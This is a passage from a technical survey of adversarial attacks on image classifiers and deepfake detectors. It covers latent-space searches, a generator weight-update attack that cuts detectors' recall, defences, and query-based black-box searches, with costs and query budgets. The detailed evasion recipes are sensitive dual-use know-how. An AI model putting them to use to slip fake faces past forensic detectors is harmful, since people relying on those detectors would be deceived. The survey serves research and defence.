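2. Decode the grid, make four randomly resized and cropped copies of the image, and average the surrogate's classification loss over them.
3. Add a penalty for every colour value that has moved by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels.
4. Change the grid so that the surrogate's loss rises and the penalty falls.
5. After every tenth step, slightly blur the difference between the current grid and the original one.
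6. Decode the grid after 150 steps and submit the image.

The experiment used 1,000 photographs and nine ImageNet classifiers. The averages in the paper include the surrogate itself, on which nearly every attack succeeds. Without it, the average success rates on the other eight are as follows:

| Surrogate | Latent search | Best competing attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89% | 82% |
| ResNet-152 | 91% | 89% |
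| VGG-16 | 98% | 77% |

All three surrogates are convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the latent search did slightly worse than the best pixel attack on the other convolutional networks. Its advantage was on vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate them to one another. It succeeded 71% of the time on the transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 50% for the best competing attack. According to the paper, this is because the decoder turns changes in the grid into smooth, broad changes in the picture that both kinds of network respond to, whereas pixel gradients exploit fine texture particular to one design.

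The latent search also changed the pictures more. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the paper's error figures correspond to a typical change of about 20 brightness levels per colour value, compared with 11 or 12 for the strongest pixel attacks. Encoding and decoding the photograph alone causes about 13 levels of error. With VGG-16, where the latent search had its largest lead, the typical change was nearly 30 levels. The penalty in the third step evidently had little effect, since varying its limit between 4 and 32 levels changed the success rate by less than half a percentage point.

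However, the attacks were about equally noticeable to eight people who judged single images as original or modified. They judged 19% of the latent search's images to be original, compared with 19% and 12% for two pixel attacks and 92% for untouched photographs. By this rough measure, the comparison is better matched for visibility than the one with forensic classifiers. The result also shows that searching a latent space doesn't ensure a natural picture. The blurring step improves image quality but lowers the success rate. Without it, the average success rate with ResNet-50 rose from 90% to 98%, and image quality fell on every measure.

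The random resizing and cropping raised average success from 82% to 90% when the search also used blurring, but only by one or two points when it didn't. Xiao and colleagues had found that a similar step slightly lowered transfer in most cases, so a tester should try the search both with and without the resizing and cropping.

For StyleGAN, the experiment is indirect evidence at best. Each position in Stable Diffusion's grid mainly affects one part of the picture, so the search alters local colour and shading, while a StyleGAN style vector can change the pose or age of a face. The target classifiers are trained to name objects, and the paper doesn't test any forensic classifier, which might recognise traces left by the decoder. Using a generator also doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer well. DiffAttack, a competing method based on a diffusion model, had an average success rate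 of only 51% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, though viewers took 57% of its images for originals.

### Why forensic classifiers may be the harder case

A face recogniser has to respond to features that StyleGAN can change, such as the shape of the eyes or jaw, whereas a forensic classifier has to detect what all StyleGAN's images have in common, whatever face they show. A latent search can't remove a trace that is present for every latent code.

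In the toy example, that trace is the rule $2x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 = 0$. Suppose that photographs usually give a clearly negative value. Training a detector to separate the two will then put a large weight on this combination. The second pair of classifiers fits the description:

$$(7, -5, 3) = 3\,(2, -2, 1) + (1, 1, 0)$$

$$(5, -7, 3) = 3\,(2, -2, 1) - (1, 1, 0)$$

Both detectors rely mainly on the trace, so they behave similarly in pixel space, where noise can disrupt the trace and fool both. A latent search can only exploit the minor cues that remain, and the detectors disagree on those because nothing in their training made them agree.

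No published experiment has directly tested this hypothesis. Li and colleagues made a similar guess, that their faces still carry invisible artifacts that the other detector can catch. They also guessed that pixel attacks overfit less to the surrogate. Changing only the noise inputs was enough to defeat both of Li's detectors, but in Xiao's experiment it fooled ArcFace only 21% of the time, even with ArcFace's own gradients. This also hints that forensic classifiers and face recognisers respond to different things, although Xiao's attack was confined to an eyeglass-shaped area, which limited what the noise could do.

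Some results fit less well. White-box latent attacks succeed on forensic classifiers almost every time, so these classifiers can't rely on fixed traces alone. Of the meta-learned faces, 64% fooled an unseen DenseNet-121, so whatever else classifiers rely on can be largely shared. A simpler explanation for the low average transfer that Mamede and colleagues measured may be that detectors also differ a great deal in pixel space. In contrast, *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that perturbations made on one detector of diffusion images also fool detectors with other training data and methods, and Carlini and Farid's pixel attack transferred well between two detectors trained on ProGAN images. But all three studies changed pixels, so they can't show whether detectors agree in the directions that a generator can reach.

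A direct test would take two forensic classifiers and two face recognisers, compute each model's gradients with respect to the same StyleGAN codes and the pixels of the resulting images, and measure the cosine similarity within each pair. If the forensic classifiers' gradients agree much less in latent space than in pixel space, and the face recognisers' gradients show no such drop, that would support the hypothesis. Adding more surrogates would then help an attacker only to a limited extent, and it would make more sense to alter the generator that leaves the traces, as Abdullah and colleagues did.

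## Changing the generator when the classifier cannot be queried

A latent search chooses among the images a generator can make, so it can't remove a trace that all of them share. Abdullah and colleagues change the generator instead. Their attack needs neither the target classifier's weights nor its outputs, unlike Carlini and Farid's search for one shared latent setting. The attacker takes a generated portrait, specifies a small change, such as adding lipstick, and adjusts the generator until a surrogate detector classifies the edited portrait as real.

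### How the attack works

StyleCLIP (Patashnik et al., 2021) makes the edits by changing a face to fit a short text description. StyleGAN2 generates the image, and CLIP, a model that places matching images and text close together, encodes the description. StyleGAN2 computes a set of scales from the style vector, and a single scale often controls one visible feature, so StyleCLIP finds the scales relevant to the description and changes only those.

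The attack adds a surrogate to this editor:

1. Take a vision foundation model, which has already learned general image features from millions of pictures. Train it to separate photographs from the generator's faces, then freeze it.
2. Edit a generated face with StyleCLIP.
3. Compute the surrogate's loss for the label "real", plus a penalty for looking different from the original face.
4. Change the generator's weights so that the total falls, and make the edit again with the new weights.
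5. After enough rounds, submit the face to the target.

If $x$ is the original face, $p$ the description, $M$ the surrogate and $\theta$ the generator's weights, the attack minimises

$$\min_\theta \; \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(M(G(x,p;\theta)),\ \text{real}\big) + \delta\, d\big(x,\, G(x,p;\theta)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, and $d$ compares the features that a VGG network computes from the two images, much as LPIPS does. No term preserves the person's identity.

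Changing $\theta$ can fool both toy classifiers in the second pair from the previous section. No latent code could do this, because every image obeyed the rule $2x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 = 0$. With the code fixed at (1, 0), the image is the first column of the generator's matrix, (1, 1, 0). Changing that column to (0.6, 1.4, −0.4) lowers the surrogate's logit from 5 to −1 and the target's from 1 to −5. The sum $2x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$ falls from 0 to −2, so the image no longer obeys the rule and the trace is removed.

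In the toy generator, changing the weights is the same as changing the pixels directly. Changes are more constrained in StyleGAN2 because its convolutions use the same weights everywhere in the picture, so an update tends to change texture or colour over a wide area. The attack adds no noise to the finished image, but the new weights could still produce something that looks like noise, and only the penalty $d$ discourages this.

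### What the attacker pays and needs

| | Latent search | Weight update |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Latent code, style vectors or noise inputs | The generator's weights |
| Traces common to all the generator's images | Remain | Can disappear |
| Work done once | Training the surrogate | Training the surrogate |
| Work done for each image | Searching for a code | Updating the weights |

Abdullah and colleagues updated the generator's weights for every image, not just once as the phrase "adversarially updated generator" suggests. Each update took 39 seconds on average. At the rental price they give for the graphics processor, $10 pays for about 840 images. Shamshad's latent search took 23 seconds per image, so updating the weights didn't save time. Abdullah and colleagues don't say whether they restored the original weights before each new face. If they didn't, later faces would have benefited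 from earlier updates.

For both methods, the attacker needs the generator's weights. The weight update also requires working training code, and Abdullah and colleagues ruled out several other generators because they lacked code or published weights. The attacker otherwise needs only public photographs and a foundation model, and the smallest of these models can run on a phone.

### The effect on eight detectors

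Abdullah and colleagues gave the defender an advantage by training all eight detectors on images from the attacker's generator. The training set had 16,000 images, half of them photographs and half StyleGAN2 faces. They started seven detectors from published versions and trained the frequency detector, DCT, from scratch on a smaller set. They adjusted the training where the recommended settings gave poor results.

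They then attacked 1,000 generated faces from the test set with each of three surrogates. EfficientNet and ViT were trained on 14 million images, and CLIP-ResNet on 400 million. The table gives each detector's recall, the share of generated faces it detects. The paper reports relative losses, so it lists DCT's fall from 99.6% to 11.6% as a loss of 88.35%.

| Detector | What it examines | No attack | EfficientNet | ViT | CLIP-ResNet |
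|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | Frequency spectrum | 99.6% | 42.4% | 46.4% | 11.6% |
| DE-FAKE | CLIP features of the image and an automatic caption | 78.8% | 19.1% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| MesoNet | Medium-scale features | 99.5% | 54.9% | 65.0% | 23.8% |
| Resynthesis | Errors left after reconstructing the image | 98.7% | 54.7% | 61.8% | 25.7% |
| CNN-F (Wang's classifier, retrained) | Features learned by a ResNet-50 | 97.1% | 58.2% | 65.8% | 28.3% |
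| Gram-Net | Texture statistics | 99.6% | 58.1% | 63.7% | 52.6% |
| Patch-Forensics | Small patches | 91.3% | 65.4% | 79.0% | 53.9% |
| UnivCLIP | CLIP features of the image | 92.2% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 80.7% |

The best surrogate raises an attacker's chance of getting a single upload past DCT from 0.4% to 88.4%. Against UnivCLIP, it more than doubles the chance, from 7.8% to 19.3%. Abdullah and colleagues report no AUC, so a different threshold might catch more of these faces.

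### Whether the attack or the edit fooled the detectors

The "no attack" column is for unedited faces. Abdullah and colleagues do not report recall for faces that StyleCLIP edited with the original weights, so part of each drop in recall may come from the edit alone. The three surrogates give a rough limit on that part, because all three attacks used the same kinds of edit and DCT still caught 46.4% of the faces made with ViT. Unless the weight update helped the detector, the edit alone can't push recall below 46.4%, and the further drop to 11.6% must come from the surrogate.

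They compared the image quality of attacked faces with that of faces that were edited but not attacked. The average CLIP score, which measures how well a face fits its description, was 0.671 to 0.675 with the attack and 0.672 without it. They also used KID (kernel inception distance), which compares two sets of images as FID does but works with smaller sets. The KID between attacked and unattacked edits was 0.005 with ViT, 0.007 with EfficientNet and 0.017 with CLIP-ResNet.

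Abdullah and colleagues consider all three distances small, but they criticise another team's fakes as low in quality, and one of those sets was also 0.017 away from photographs. This doesn't prove that the CLIP-ResNet faces look bad, because the comparison sets differ and no human judges rated the faces. However, CLIP-ResNet, the surrogate that fooled the most detectors, also changed the pictures most, and ViT, which changed them least, was the weakest against six of the eight detectors. CLIP-ResNet's success may therefore be partly due to larger changes as well as better features.

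In four of seven example pairs, Abdullah and colleagues identified a difference between the attacked and unattacked edit, such as lighter skin or green eyes. None of these differences was in the description. The attacker requested only the lipstick, but updating the weights can alter other features too.

### Why the frequency detector fell furthest

DCT breaks an image down into patterns of different fineness and applies a simple linear classifier to their strengths. Generated faces can normally be recognized by regular peaks in this spectrum, which come from the way a GAN enlarges its feature maps. When Abdullah and colleagues averaged the spectrum over 1,000 attacked faces, the peaks were no longer clear and the spectrum resembled that of photographs. This surprised them because no surrogate used frequency features. A likely explanation is that the surrogates respond to the same traces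 in some other form, and that a linear classifier that relies on a few peaks has little other evidence to use once they fade.

UnivCLIP keeps CLIP fixed and trains only one layer on top, so its features don't depend on any one generator's traces. DE-FAKE also uses CLIP, but in the original results it lost more of its recall than DCT did with two of the three surrogates. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that the automatic captions were the cause.

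A later replication suggests that the DE-FAKE result itself may be wrong. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, came within 3% of the published losses for DCT, CNN-F and Resynthesis, but not for two other detectors:

| Relative loss of recall | EfficientNet | ViT | CLIP-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE-FAKE, original | 76% | 78% | 80% |
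| DE-FAKE, replication | 27% | 29% | 40% |
| Patch-Forensics, original | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Patch-Forensics, replication | 43% | 34% | 73% |

They contacted the original team, but the discrepancy was still unresolved when they submitted their paper. If the new figures are right, DE-FAKE lost less than DCT with every surrogate, which supports foundation models more strongly than the original table does. Patch-Forensics would no longer be among the more robust detectors.

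The attack also made little difference to D3, a third detector that uses CLIP. Shahjahan and colleagues measured its accuracy at 80.8% on the ordinary StyleGAN2 test set and between 78.8% and 85.9% on the three attacked sets, so it wasn't especially good at recognising these faces with or without the attack.

### Defences

Abdullah and colleagues first tried a defence that used a detector built like UnivCLIP on a foundation model trained on two billion image-text pairs. It caught 97.6% of ordinary fakes and lost at most 0.41% of that recall under any of the three attacks. Size can't explain the advantage, since this model has 351 million parameters and the CLIP-ResNet surrogate has 623 million. The difference in training data is a more plausible reason, although the architecture also changed.

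The next test would be to give the attacker the same foundation model, but Abdullah and colleagues couldn't run it because the model and StyleCLIP needed incompatible software versions. The near-zero loss has therefore been shown only against attackers with weaker surrogates. The researchers warn of an arms race over who has the better foundation model.

Their second defence was adversarial training, which means retraining a detector on attacked images. They retrained Gram-Net, UnivCLIP and Patch-Forensics on faces made with CLIP-ResNet. They then let the attacker adapt by retraining the surrogate on the same faces, and made 1,000 new faces. Gram-Net's relative loss of recall fell from 47.2% to 3.4%, UnivCLIP's from 12.5% to 1.1% and Patch-Forensics' from 41.0% to 15.6%.

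Abdullah and colleagues call retraining a temporary measure because some loss remains and an attacker with a different strategy could produce faces unlike those in the retraining set. Their adaptive attacker was also rather limited, because it used the same method, the same type of surrogate and the same fakes to learn from as the defender. A defender also has to collect attacked images before retraining, which is difficult if the detector has classified them as photographs.

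Shahjahan and colleagues avoided the need for attacked images by giving detectors better frequency statistics. The most important is kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]$$

Here $X$ is the strength of a fine pattern in the image, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 1% of the values come from one five times as wide, the variance rises by only 24%, but the kurtosis rises to about 14. An attack can therefore bring the average spectrum close to that of photographs and still leave rare spikes in individual images, which averaging over 1,000 faces would hide.

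With these statistics, DCT's relative loss under the CLIP-ResNet attack fell from 88% to 10%, CNN-F's from 71% to 15% and Resynthesis' from 74% to 25%. Shahjahan and colleagues found an average kurtosis of 3.2 for photographs and 22.4 for attacked faces, but they counted only images that their improved detector had classified correctly, so the true gap is probably smaller.

The attack had not been designed to control kurtosis. In a preliminary test where it was, the improved DCT detector lost about 30% of its recall. This loss is still far smaller than 88%, but it shows that attackers can also target the new statistic.

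Their best-known figure, an increase in D3's accuracy from 81.9% to 97.15% "under attack", is weaker evidence. The test images appear to be the ordinary photographs and unattacked StyleGAN2 faces on which Abdullah and colleagues had trained their surrogates. Shahjahan and colleagues also trained the improved version on StyleGAN2 faces but tested the original as published, so the extra training may explain part of the increase. It may also explain part of the 9 to 17 percentage point increase on the sets that contain attacked faces, which include those made for adversarial training.

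### How closely the surrogate has to resemble the target

The attacker in this experiment never queries the target detector, but the surrogates and the detectors were trained on different images from the same two sources, StyleGAN2 and FFHQ, a public collection of portrait photographs. Abdullah and colleagues didn't test a detector trained on photographs from another collection or faces from another generator, so the results don't show how much of the attack's success depends on the shared sources.

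A shared design between surrogate and target seems to matter less for the weight update than for pixel noise. In *RAID* (2025), noise made against one CLIP-based detector fooled the other CLIP-based ones at least 77.6% of the time, but two convolutional detectors at most 5.5% of the time. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) also found poor transfer between these two families. Against the weight update, however, UnivCLIP resisted best even though it is the detector closest in construction to the CLIP-ResNet surrogate, while convolutional detectors such as MesoNet and CNN-F missed over 70% of the faces. This would make sense if the new weights remove traces that many kinds of detector use.

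That explanation would be more convincing if someone had run a latent search with the same surrogates. On average, 63% of the CLIP-ResNet faces passed the eight detectors, compared with 36% for Shamshad's best latent search against an unseen detector. But the detectors, surrogates and edits all differ between the two studies, so the gap can't be attributed to the weight update.

The attack has also been tried only on faces. Abdullah and colleagues suggest extending it to Stable Diffusion by using a classifier to guide the generation, but leave this for later work. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) optimises a diffusion generator to fool a detector, with a similar penalty on visible damage. Because it uses feedback from the target detector, it helps a developer find weak spots but doesn't test what an attacker could do without access.

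## Black-box search by querying the classifier

An attacker who can query the target classifier doesn't have to rely on the classifier's resemblance to a surrogate. Each answer shows on which side of the decision boundary an image lies, and a search can use these answers to find a misclassified face that is still close to the one the attacker wants. The drawback is the number of queries, which can reach 20,000 for one image in Latent-HSJA, the StyleGAN attack by Na and colleagues. Latent-HSJA also starts from photographs, so it first needs a latent code for each one.

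### Inversion: finding a code for a photograph

Inversion is commonly done by optimisation or with an encoder. Optimisation starts from an initial code and adjusts it in gradient steps to make the generated image more like the photograph. These gradients come from the generator, so the attacker doesn't need access to the classifier. An encoder is a separate network that learns from many images to predict a code directly. Training it takes work, but each photograph then needs only one pass. Hybrid methods combine the two.

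Na and colleagues require that the classifier $F$ give a photograph $x$ and its reconstruction the same label:

$$F(x) = F(G(E(x)))$$

where $E$ is the inversion method. Their attack uses two photographs, a source whose appearance the attacker wants to keep and a target image from the class the attacker wants the classifier to output. If the source's reconstruction already had a different label, a later misclassification might be due to poor inversion. The target's reconstruction must keep its label because the search has to begin inside the target class.

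All 100 pairs of photographs and codes in the experiments met this condition, but the paper doesn't report how many others failed it. The condition is also a weak test of likeness, because a gender classifier would give the same label to a woman's photograph and to a reconstruction that looks like a different woman.

The reconstruction of a real photograph is a generated image, so a tester of a forensic classifier should check that the classifier labels it "fake". The tester can avoid inversion by starting from a generated face whose latent code is known.

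Na and colleagues found optimised codes unsuitable because they can overfit severely, which can make the attack fail, though they give no failure rate. A likely reason is that an optimiser can leave the part of W+ that the mapping network normally uses, as it did when Abdal and colleagues reproduced cats with a face generator. A code from outside that part may reproduce a photograph very well while the codes around it give distorted faces, and Latent-HSJA has to search those surrounding codes.

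They therefore used an encoder called pSp (pixel2style2pixel), which predicts a separate style vector for each of the 18 layers. An encoder's codes may reproduce the photograph less exactly, but they gave the search a usable starting point.

### Searching with labels alone

*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017), which predates StyleGAN, used a simple search that needs only the classifier's labels. The search maps the input to a latent code, adds random changes of limited length to that code, and queries the classifier with the resulting images. If none of them changes the label, it tries longer changes. Otherwise, it returns the code closest to the original among those that changed the label.

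This search gains no information about which direction to take, which is a serious handicap in a large space. Suppose the boundary is flat and 1 unit away. In W+, which has 9,216 dimensions, a random change would need a length of about 96, the square root of 9,216, to have even a one-in-six chance of crossing it.

HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), a pixel attack that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses the labels to estimate a direction. Latent-HSJA applies the same method to codes in W+:

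1. Encode the source photograph as $w_{src}$ and the target photograph as $w_{trg}$. Start at $w = w_{trg}$.
2. Bisect the line between $w$ and $w_{src}$. Generate the image at the midpoint and query the classifier. If it gives the target label, continue with the half nearer the source, and otherwise with the half nearer $w$. Stop just inside the target class.
3. Generate $B$ images from codes very close to this point, each shifted in a random direction, and query the classifier with all of them.
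4. Estimate from the labels which direction leads most directly into the target class.
5. Take a step in that direction. If the new image doesn't have the target label, halve the step until it does.
6. Go back to step 2.

The fifth step moves away from the boundary and may also move away from the source. The gain comes from the next bisection, which approaches the source along a different line and can meet the boundary at a closer point. The search is trying to solve

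$$\min_w \; \|w - w_{src}\|_2 \quad\text{such that}\quad F(G(w)) = t$$

where $t$ is the target label. Because it only keeps codes with that label, its success rate is always 100%. How closely the result resembles the source is the real measure of success.

### Estimating a direction from yes-or-no answers

Let $u_b$ be the random direction of probe $b$, with length 1, and $\delta$ the size of the shift. The answer $\phi_b$ is $+1$ if the classifier gives $G(w + \delta u_b)$ the target label and $-1$ if it doesn't. The estimate is

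$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\phi_b - \bar\phi)\,u_b$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average answer. The sum adds directions that kept the target label and subtracts those that lost it. HSJA then scales the result to length 1.

Subtracting the average helps because bisection never stops exactly on the boundary. If 90 of 100 probes keep the target label, the average is 0.8. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the other ten gets a weight of −1.8, so the two groups contribute equally. Without the subtraction, the 90 nearly uninformative answers would add mostly noise.

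The three-pixel generator illustrates one round. With the first forensic classifier, the code $(z_1, z_2)$ has a logit of $3z_1 - z_2 - 1$. The source (1, 0) has a logit of 2, so the classifier labels it "fake". If the attacker knows that (1, 3), with a logit of −1, passes as real, bisection between the two codes finds the boundary at (1, 2), a distance of 2 from the source.

The attacker now makes four probes, raising and lowering each number slightly. Lowering $z_1$ or raising $z_2$ gives "real", and the opposite changes give "fake", so the estimate points along (−1, 1). The best direction is (−3, 1), but the attacker can't tell from four labels that $z_1$ matters three times as much. A step of length 2 followed by another bisection still reaches (0.63, 0.89), which is 0.97 from the source. The closest code on the boundary is 0.63 from the source.

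### What the smaller space saves

The classifiers of Na and colleagues shrink every image to 256 by 256 pixels, which leaves 196,608 colour values, about 21 times as many as the 9,216 numbers in W+. The same number of probes gives a more accurate direction in the smaller space. For a flat boundary and far fewer probes than dimensions, the cosine between the estimated and the true direction is roughly

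$$\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 100 probes, this gives 0.083 in W+ and 0.018 in pixel space. Both estimates are poor, at about 85 and 89 degrees from the true direction, but the pixel search would need over 2,100 probes to match the latent one.

Most of the queries go to these probes. Chen and colleagues use 100 in the first round and $100\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$. A bisection in W+ takes about 20 queries at their stopping precision. With these settings, 500 queries are enough for about three rounds, 5,000 for 16 and 20,000 for a little over 40. Na and colleagues don't say whether they changed the settings.

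The probes can be too small for a live service. Chen and colleagues set their size to the current distance from the source divided by $d$, which in W+ is 1/9,216 of that distance. Two probes may therefore differ by much less than one brightness level in most pixels. An attacker who uploads ordinary 8-bit images would send nearly identical pictures and would probably need larger probes. Random variation in the service's answers would also disrupt the bisection, since one wrong answer can discard the half that contains the boundary. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HSJA to classifiers whose answers vary in this way.

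### Where the pixel search overtakes

Na and colleagues compared Latent-HSJA with ordinary HSJA on a classifier of 307 identities and on a gender classifier. They scored similarity with a measure for which they cite a face recognition model, where higher is better, and also reported LPIPS. The results for identity are as follows:

| Queries | Similarity, pixel search | Similarity, latent search | LPIPS, pixel search | LPIPS, latent search |
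|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| 1,000 | 0.569 | 0.719 | 0.287 | 0.119 |
| 3,000 | 0.663 | 0.779 | 0.187 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

After somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, the pixel search overtakes the latent search on similarity, but it does so on LPIPS only after 10,000. On the gender classifier, the latent search starts further ahead, with a similarity of 0.769 at 500 queries compared with 0.546 for the pixel search. By 20,000 queries, its similarity is 0.828, below the pixel search's 0.886, while the LPIPS distances are almost equal.

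The latent search does better after few queries because its intermediate images are still faces. StyleGAN turns the midpoint between two latent codes into a face with some features of each person, whereas a pixel search starts from something like a double exposure at the midpoint between two photographs and then adds noise to it. Stopping a pixel search early therefore leaves obvious damage. In targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs, the median distances that Chen and colleagues report for HSJA correspond to a typical change of 47 brightness levels per colour value after 1,000 queries, 25 after 5,000 and 7 after 20,000.

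With enough queries, however, the pixel search can get very close to the source image, because faint noise is enough to fool most classifiers. The latent search is limited to images that the generator can make, and the closest of these with the target label may still look rather different from the source, no matter how many queries the search uses. For the toy classifier with weights (7, −5, 3) and the starting image (1, 1, 0), the nearest point on the boundary is 0.55 away in pixel space, but the nearest one that the generator can produce is 3.5 away.

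The results fit this explanation. Between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, the latent search gained only 0.022 in similarity, while the pixel search gained 0.167. But the latent search may also have been stuck at a poor solution. Chen and colleagues warn that a targeted search from an arbitrary image of the target class can end in a bad local minimum. A tester could check for this by starting searches from several photographs of the target person. If every search levels off at about the same similarity, the limit is more likely to be the generator.

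Another possible problem is that the search minimises distance in W+, which doesn't always reflect how similar two images look. Na and colleagues report that some results were unacceptable even though their latent codes were close to the source image's.

They suggest combining the two attacks, though they didn't test this. The latent search could run for the first few thousand queries, and the pixel search could then continue from its result. If the pixel search moved towards the original photograph, it could also remove some of the inversion error. The combined attack would add some pixel noise, which a latent attack is meant to avoid.

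### The photograph is missing from the comparison

Na and colleagues measured similarity against a different image for each attack. They compared the pixel search's result with the source photograph, but the latent search's result with $G(w_{src})$, the photograph's reconstruction. The latent attack's score therefore leaves out any difference between the photograph and its reconstruction, although a person who knows the original face would see it.

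They don't report how accurate the reconstructions were, but we can estimate how much this could matter. If the similarity score is a cosine and the errors from inversion and from the attack are unrelated, the two similarities multiply. With a reconstruction similarity of 0.8 to the photograph, the latent attack's score at 20,000 queries would fall from 0.819 to about 0.66, which the pixel search reaches after 3,000. At 500 queries, a reconstruction similarity of 0.81 would erase the latent attack's lead.

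The early advantage may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table, or even absent, when the attacker has to preserve a particular photograph. The comparison is fair if the attacker starts from a StyleGAN face with a known code, because there is then no inversion error.

### The cost of 20,000 queries

At the query price Na and colleagues gave in 2022, the full search costs $20 per image. Stopping after 5,000 queries costs $5 and reduces similarity only slightly, while stopping after 500 costs 50 cents. An earlier unrestricted attack, based on translating one image into another, needed hundreds of thousands of queries, which would cost hundreds of dollars per image.

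Sending thousands of queries need not take long. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, 20,000 queries take about 11 minutes. But they also noted that a service could treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud and block them.

Spending $20 to fool a forensic classifier only makes sense if the attacker has to keep a particular face, since generating a different one is otherwise far cheaper. Even then, Latent-HSJA has to start from a face that the classifier already accepts as real.

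With Clarifai's permission, Na and colleagues also attacked its celebrity recognition service, which recognises more than 10,000 people. Five runs of about 20,000 queries each, using random pairs of celebrities, gave an average similarity of 0.694 and an LPIPS distance of 0.125. Against their own classifier, the attack had produced results this close after roughly 1,000 queries.

They conclude that Clarifai's service is more robust than their classifier. That may be true, but they tested only five pairs and don't report the spread between runs. Hitting one identity among 10,000 is also harder than hitting one among 307. They report no pixel attack on the service, so the test doesn't show whether searching in latent space was an advantage there.

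### A later claim of 100% success

*Untargeted Evasion Attacks on Deep Neural Networks Using StyleGAN* (Kwon, 2025) reports a 100% success rate in a black-box setting after 3,000 iterations. The method closely resembles Latent-HSJA. It encodes an original and a random photograph with pSp, then applies HSJA in W+, but any wrong label counts as a success.

The attacker has only hard-label access to the classifier and needs a generator suited to it. Kwon assumes that the attacker doesn't know the classifier's training data, yet describes the generator as trained on CelebA-HQ, the same collection of celebrity portraits used to train the main classifier. An attacker who didn't know the training data might have to use a less suitable generator.

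The abstract's 3,000 iterations are also more than the attack needed to succeed. In a second experiment, with another classifier and photo collection, Kwon gives these results:

| Iterations | Success rate | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 0.24 |
| 300 | 100% | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.13 |
| 3,000 | 100% | 0.06 |

The main experiment also reached 100% at 300 iterations. The remaining iterations only make the image more like the original.

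The 67% success rate is hard to reconcile with the algorithm, because a search that starts from a misclassified image and keeps only misclassified images should succeed every time, however soon it stops. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but perhaps some of the random photographs had the same label as the original.

It is also unclear how many queries an iteration uses. If an iteration were a full round of HSJA with the original settings, 3,000 iterations would take about 11 million queries. The paper's reported running time of 4 minutes and 20 seconds, or 0.09 seconds per iteration, is far too short for that. One or a few queries per iteration is more plausible. At one query per iteration, the attack would cost $3 at Clarifai's price.

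It is unclear even which classifier the paper attacks. It describes a classifier that identifies 307 people and, elsewhere, one that predicts gender, but its examples include class number 3,911. A tester would need to repeat the experiment before relying on the paper for a query budget. Its 100% success rate also adds little to the earlier result, since Latent-HSJA, too, succeeds every time by construction.

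### Adding the latent change to the original photograph

In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) name inversion error as one of their main criticisms of Latent-HSJA. They argue that the reconstruction loses fine texture and can change what the picture shows. They also argue that the generator offers too few directions, which makes the search stall, and that a generator trained on faces can't be used for other subjects.

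Their method, LGC, adds only the *difference* between two generated images to the photograph:

$$x' = x + G(z) - G(z_s)$$

Here $z_s$ is the photograph's code and $z$ is the code that the search changes. If $z = z_s$, the result is exactly the photograph, even if the reconstruction is poor. When $z$ is close to $z_s$, most of the reconstruction error appears in both generated images and cancels out.

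For $G$ they use an autoencoder trained on ImageNet instead of StyleGAN. They also replace HSJA's straight-line bisection with a search along a semicircle, whose ends are $z_s$ and the current boundary point. If these are a distance $D$ apart, a point on the semicircle at an angle $\psi$ from the straight line between them is

$$D\cos\psi$$

from $z_s$. No point is farther away than $D$, and turning by 60 degrees halves the distance. The estimated direction determines which way the semicircle bends, and labels guide a bisection along it to a new boundary point. The first estimate uses 30 probes, compared with HSJA's 100.

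In an actual attack, using differences still leaves a search space of at most $k$ dimensions. The photograph fixes $G(z_s)$ and only $z$ can change, so the possible results are the generator's images shifted by a constant. The shift helps because it makes the search start at the photograph itself. Khine and colleagues say that using differences expands the search space from $k$ dimensions to as many as $2k$, but their proof gives only an upper limit and covers differences between *any* two generated images.

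They compare LGC with Latent-HSJA on face classifiers. The LPIPS distances are:

| Queries | Identity, Latent-HSJA | Identity, LGC | Gender, Latent-HSJA | Gender, LGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.119 | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.111 |
| 3,000 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| 5,000 | 0.061 | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.010 |

LGC is far better from 3,000 queries on, but at 1,000 queries its LPIPS on gender is about twice as high, so the paper's claim that LGC does better at all budgets is wrong.

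Khine and colleagues appear to have copied their figures for HSJA and Latent-HSJA from Na and colleagues instead of running the attacks again, since every digit matches. The photographs and trained classifiers may therefore differ between the two papers. Khine and colleagues report a similarity of 0.9999 for LGC on identity at 10,000 queries, compared with 0.811 for Latent-HSJA. But they call the measure "Structural Similarity", whereas Na and colleagues cite a face recognition model for theirs. If the measures differ, the numbers aren't comparable.

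In targeted attacks, when the starting code doesn't give the target label, LGC adjusts it with up to 50 gradient steps that minimise a classification loss. The paper doesn't specify which classifier supplies the gradients. If it is the classifier under attack, those searches aren't black-box. This could affect the identity results but not the gender results, which come from untargeted attacks.

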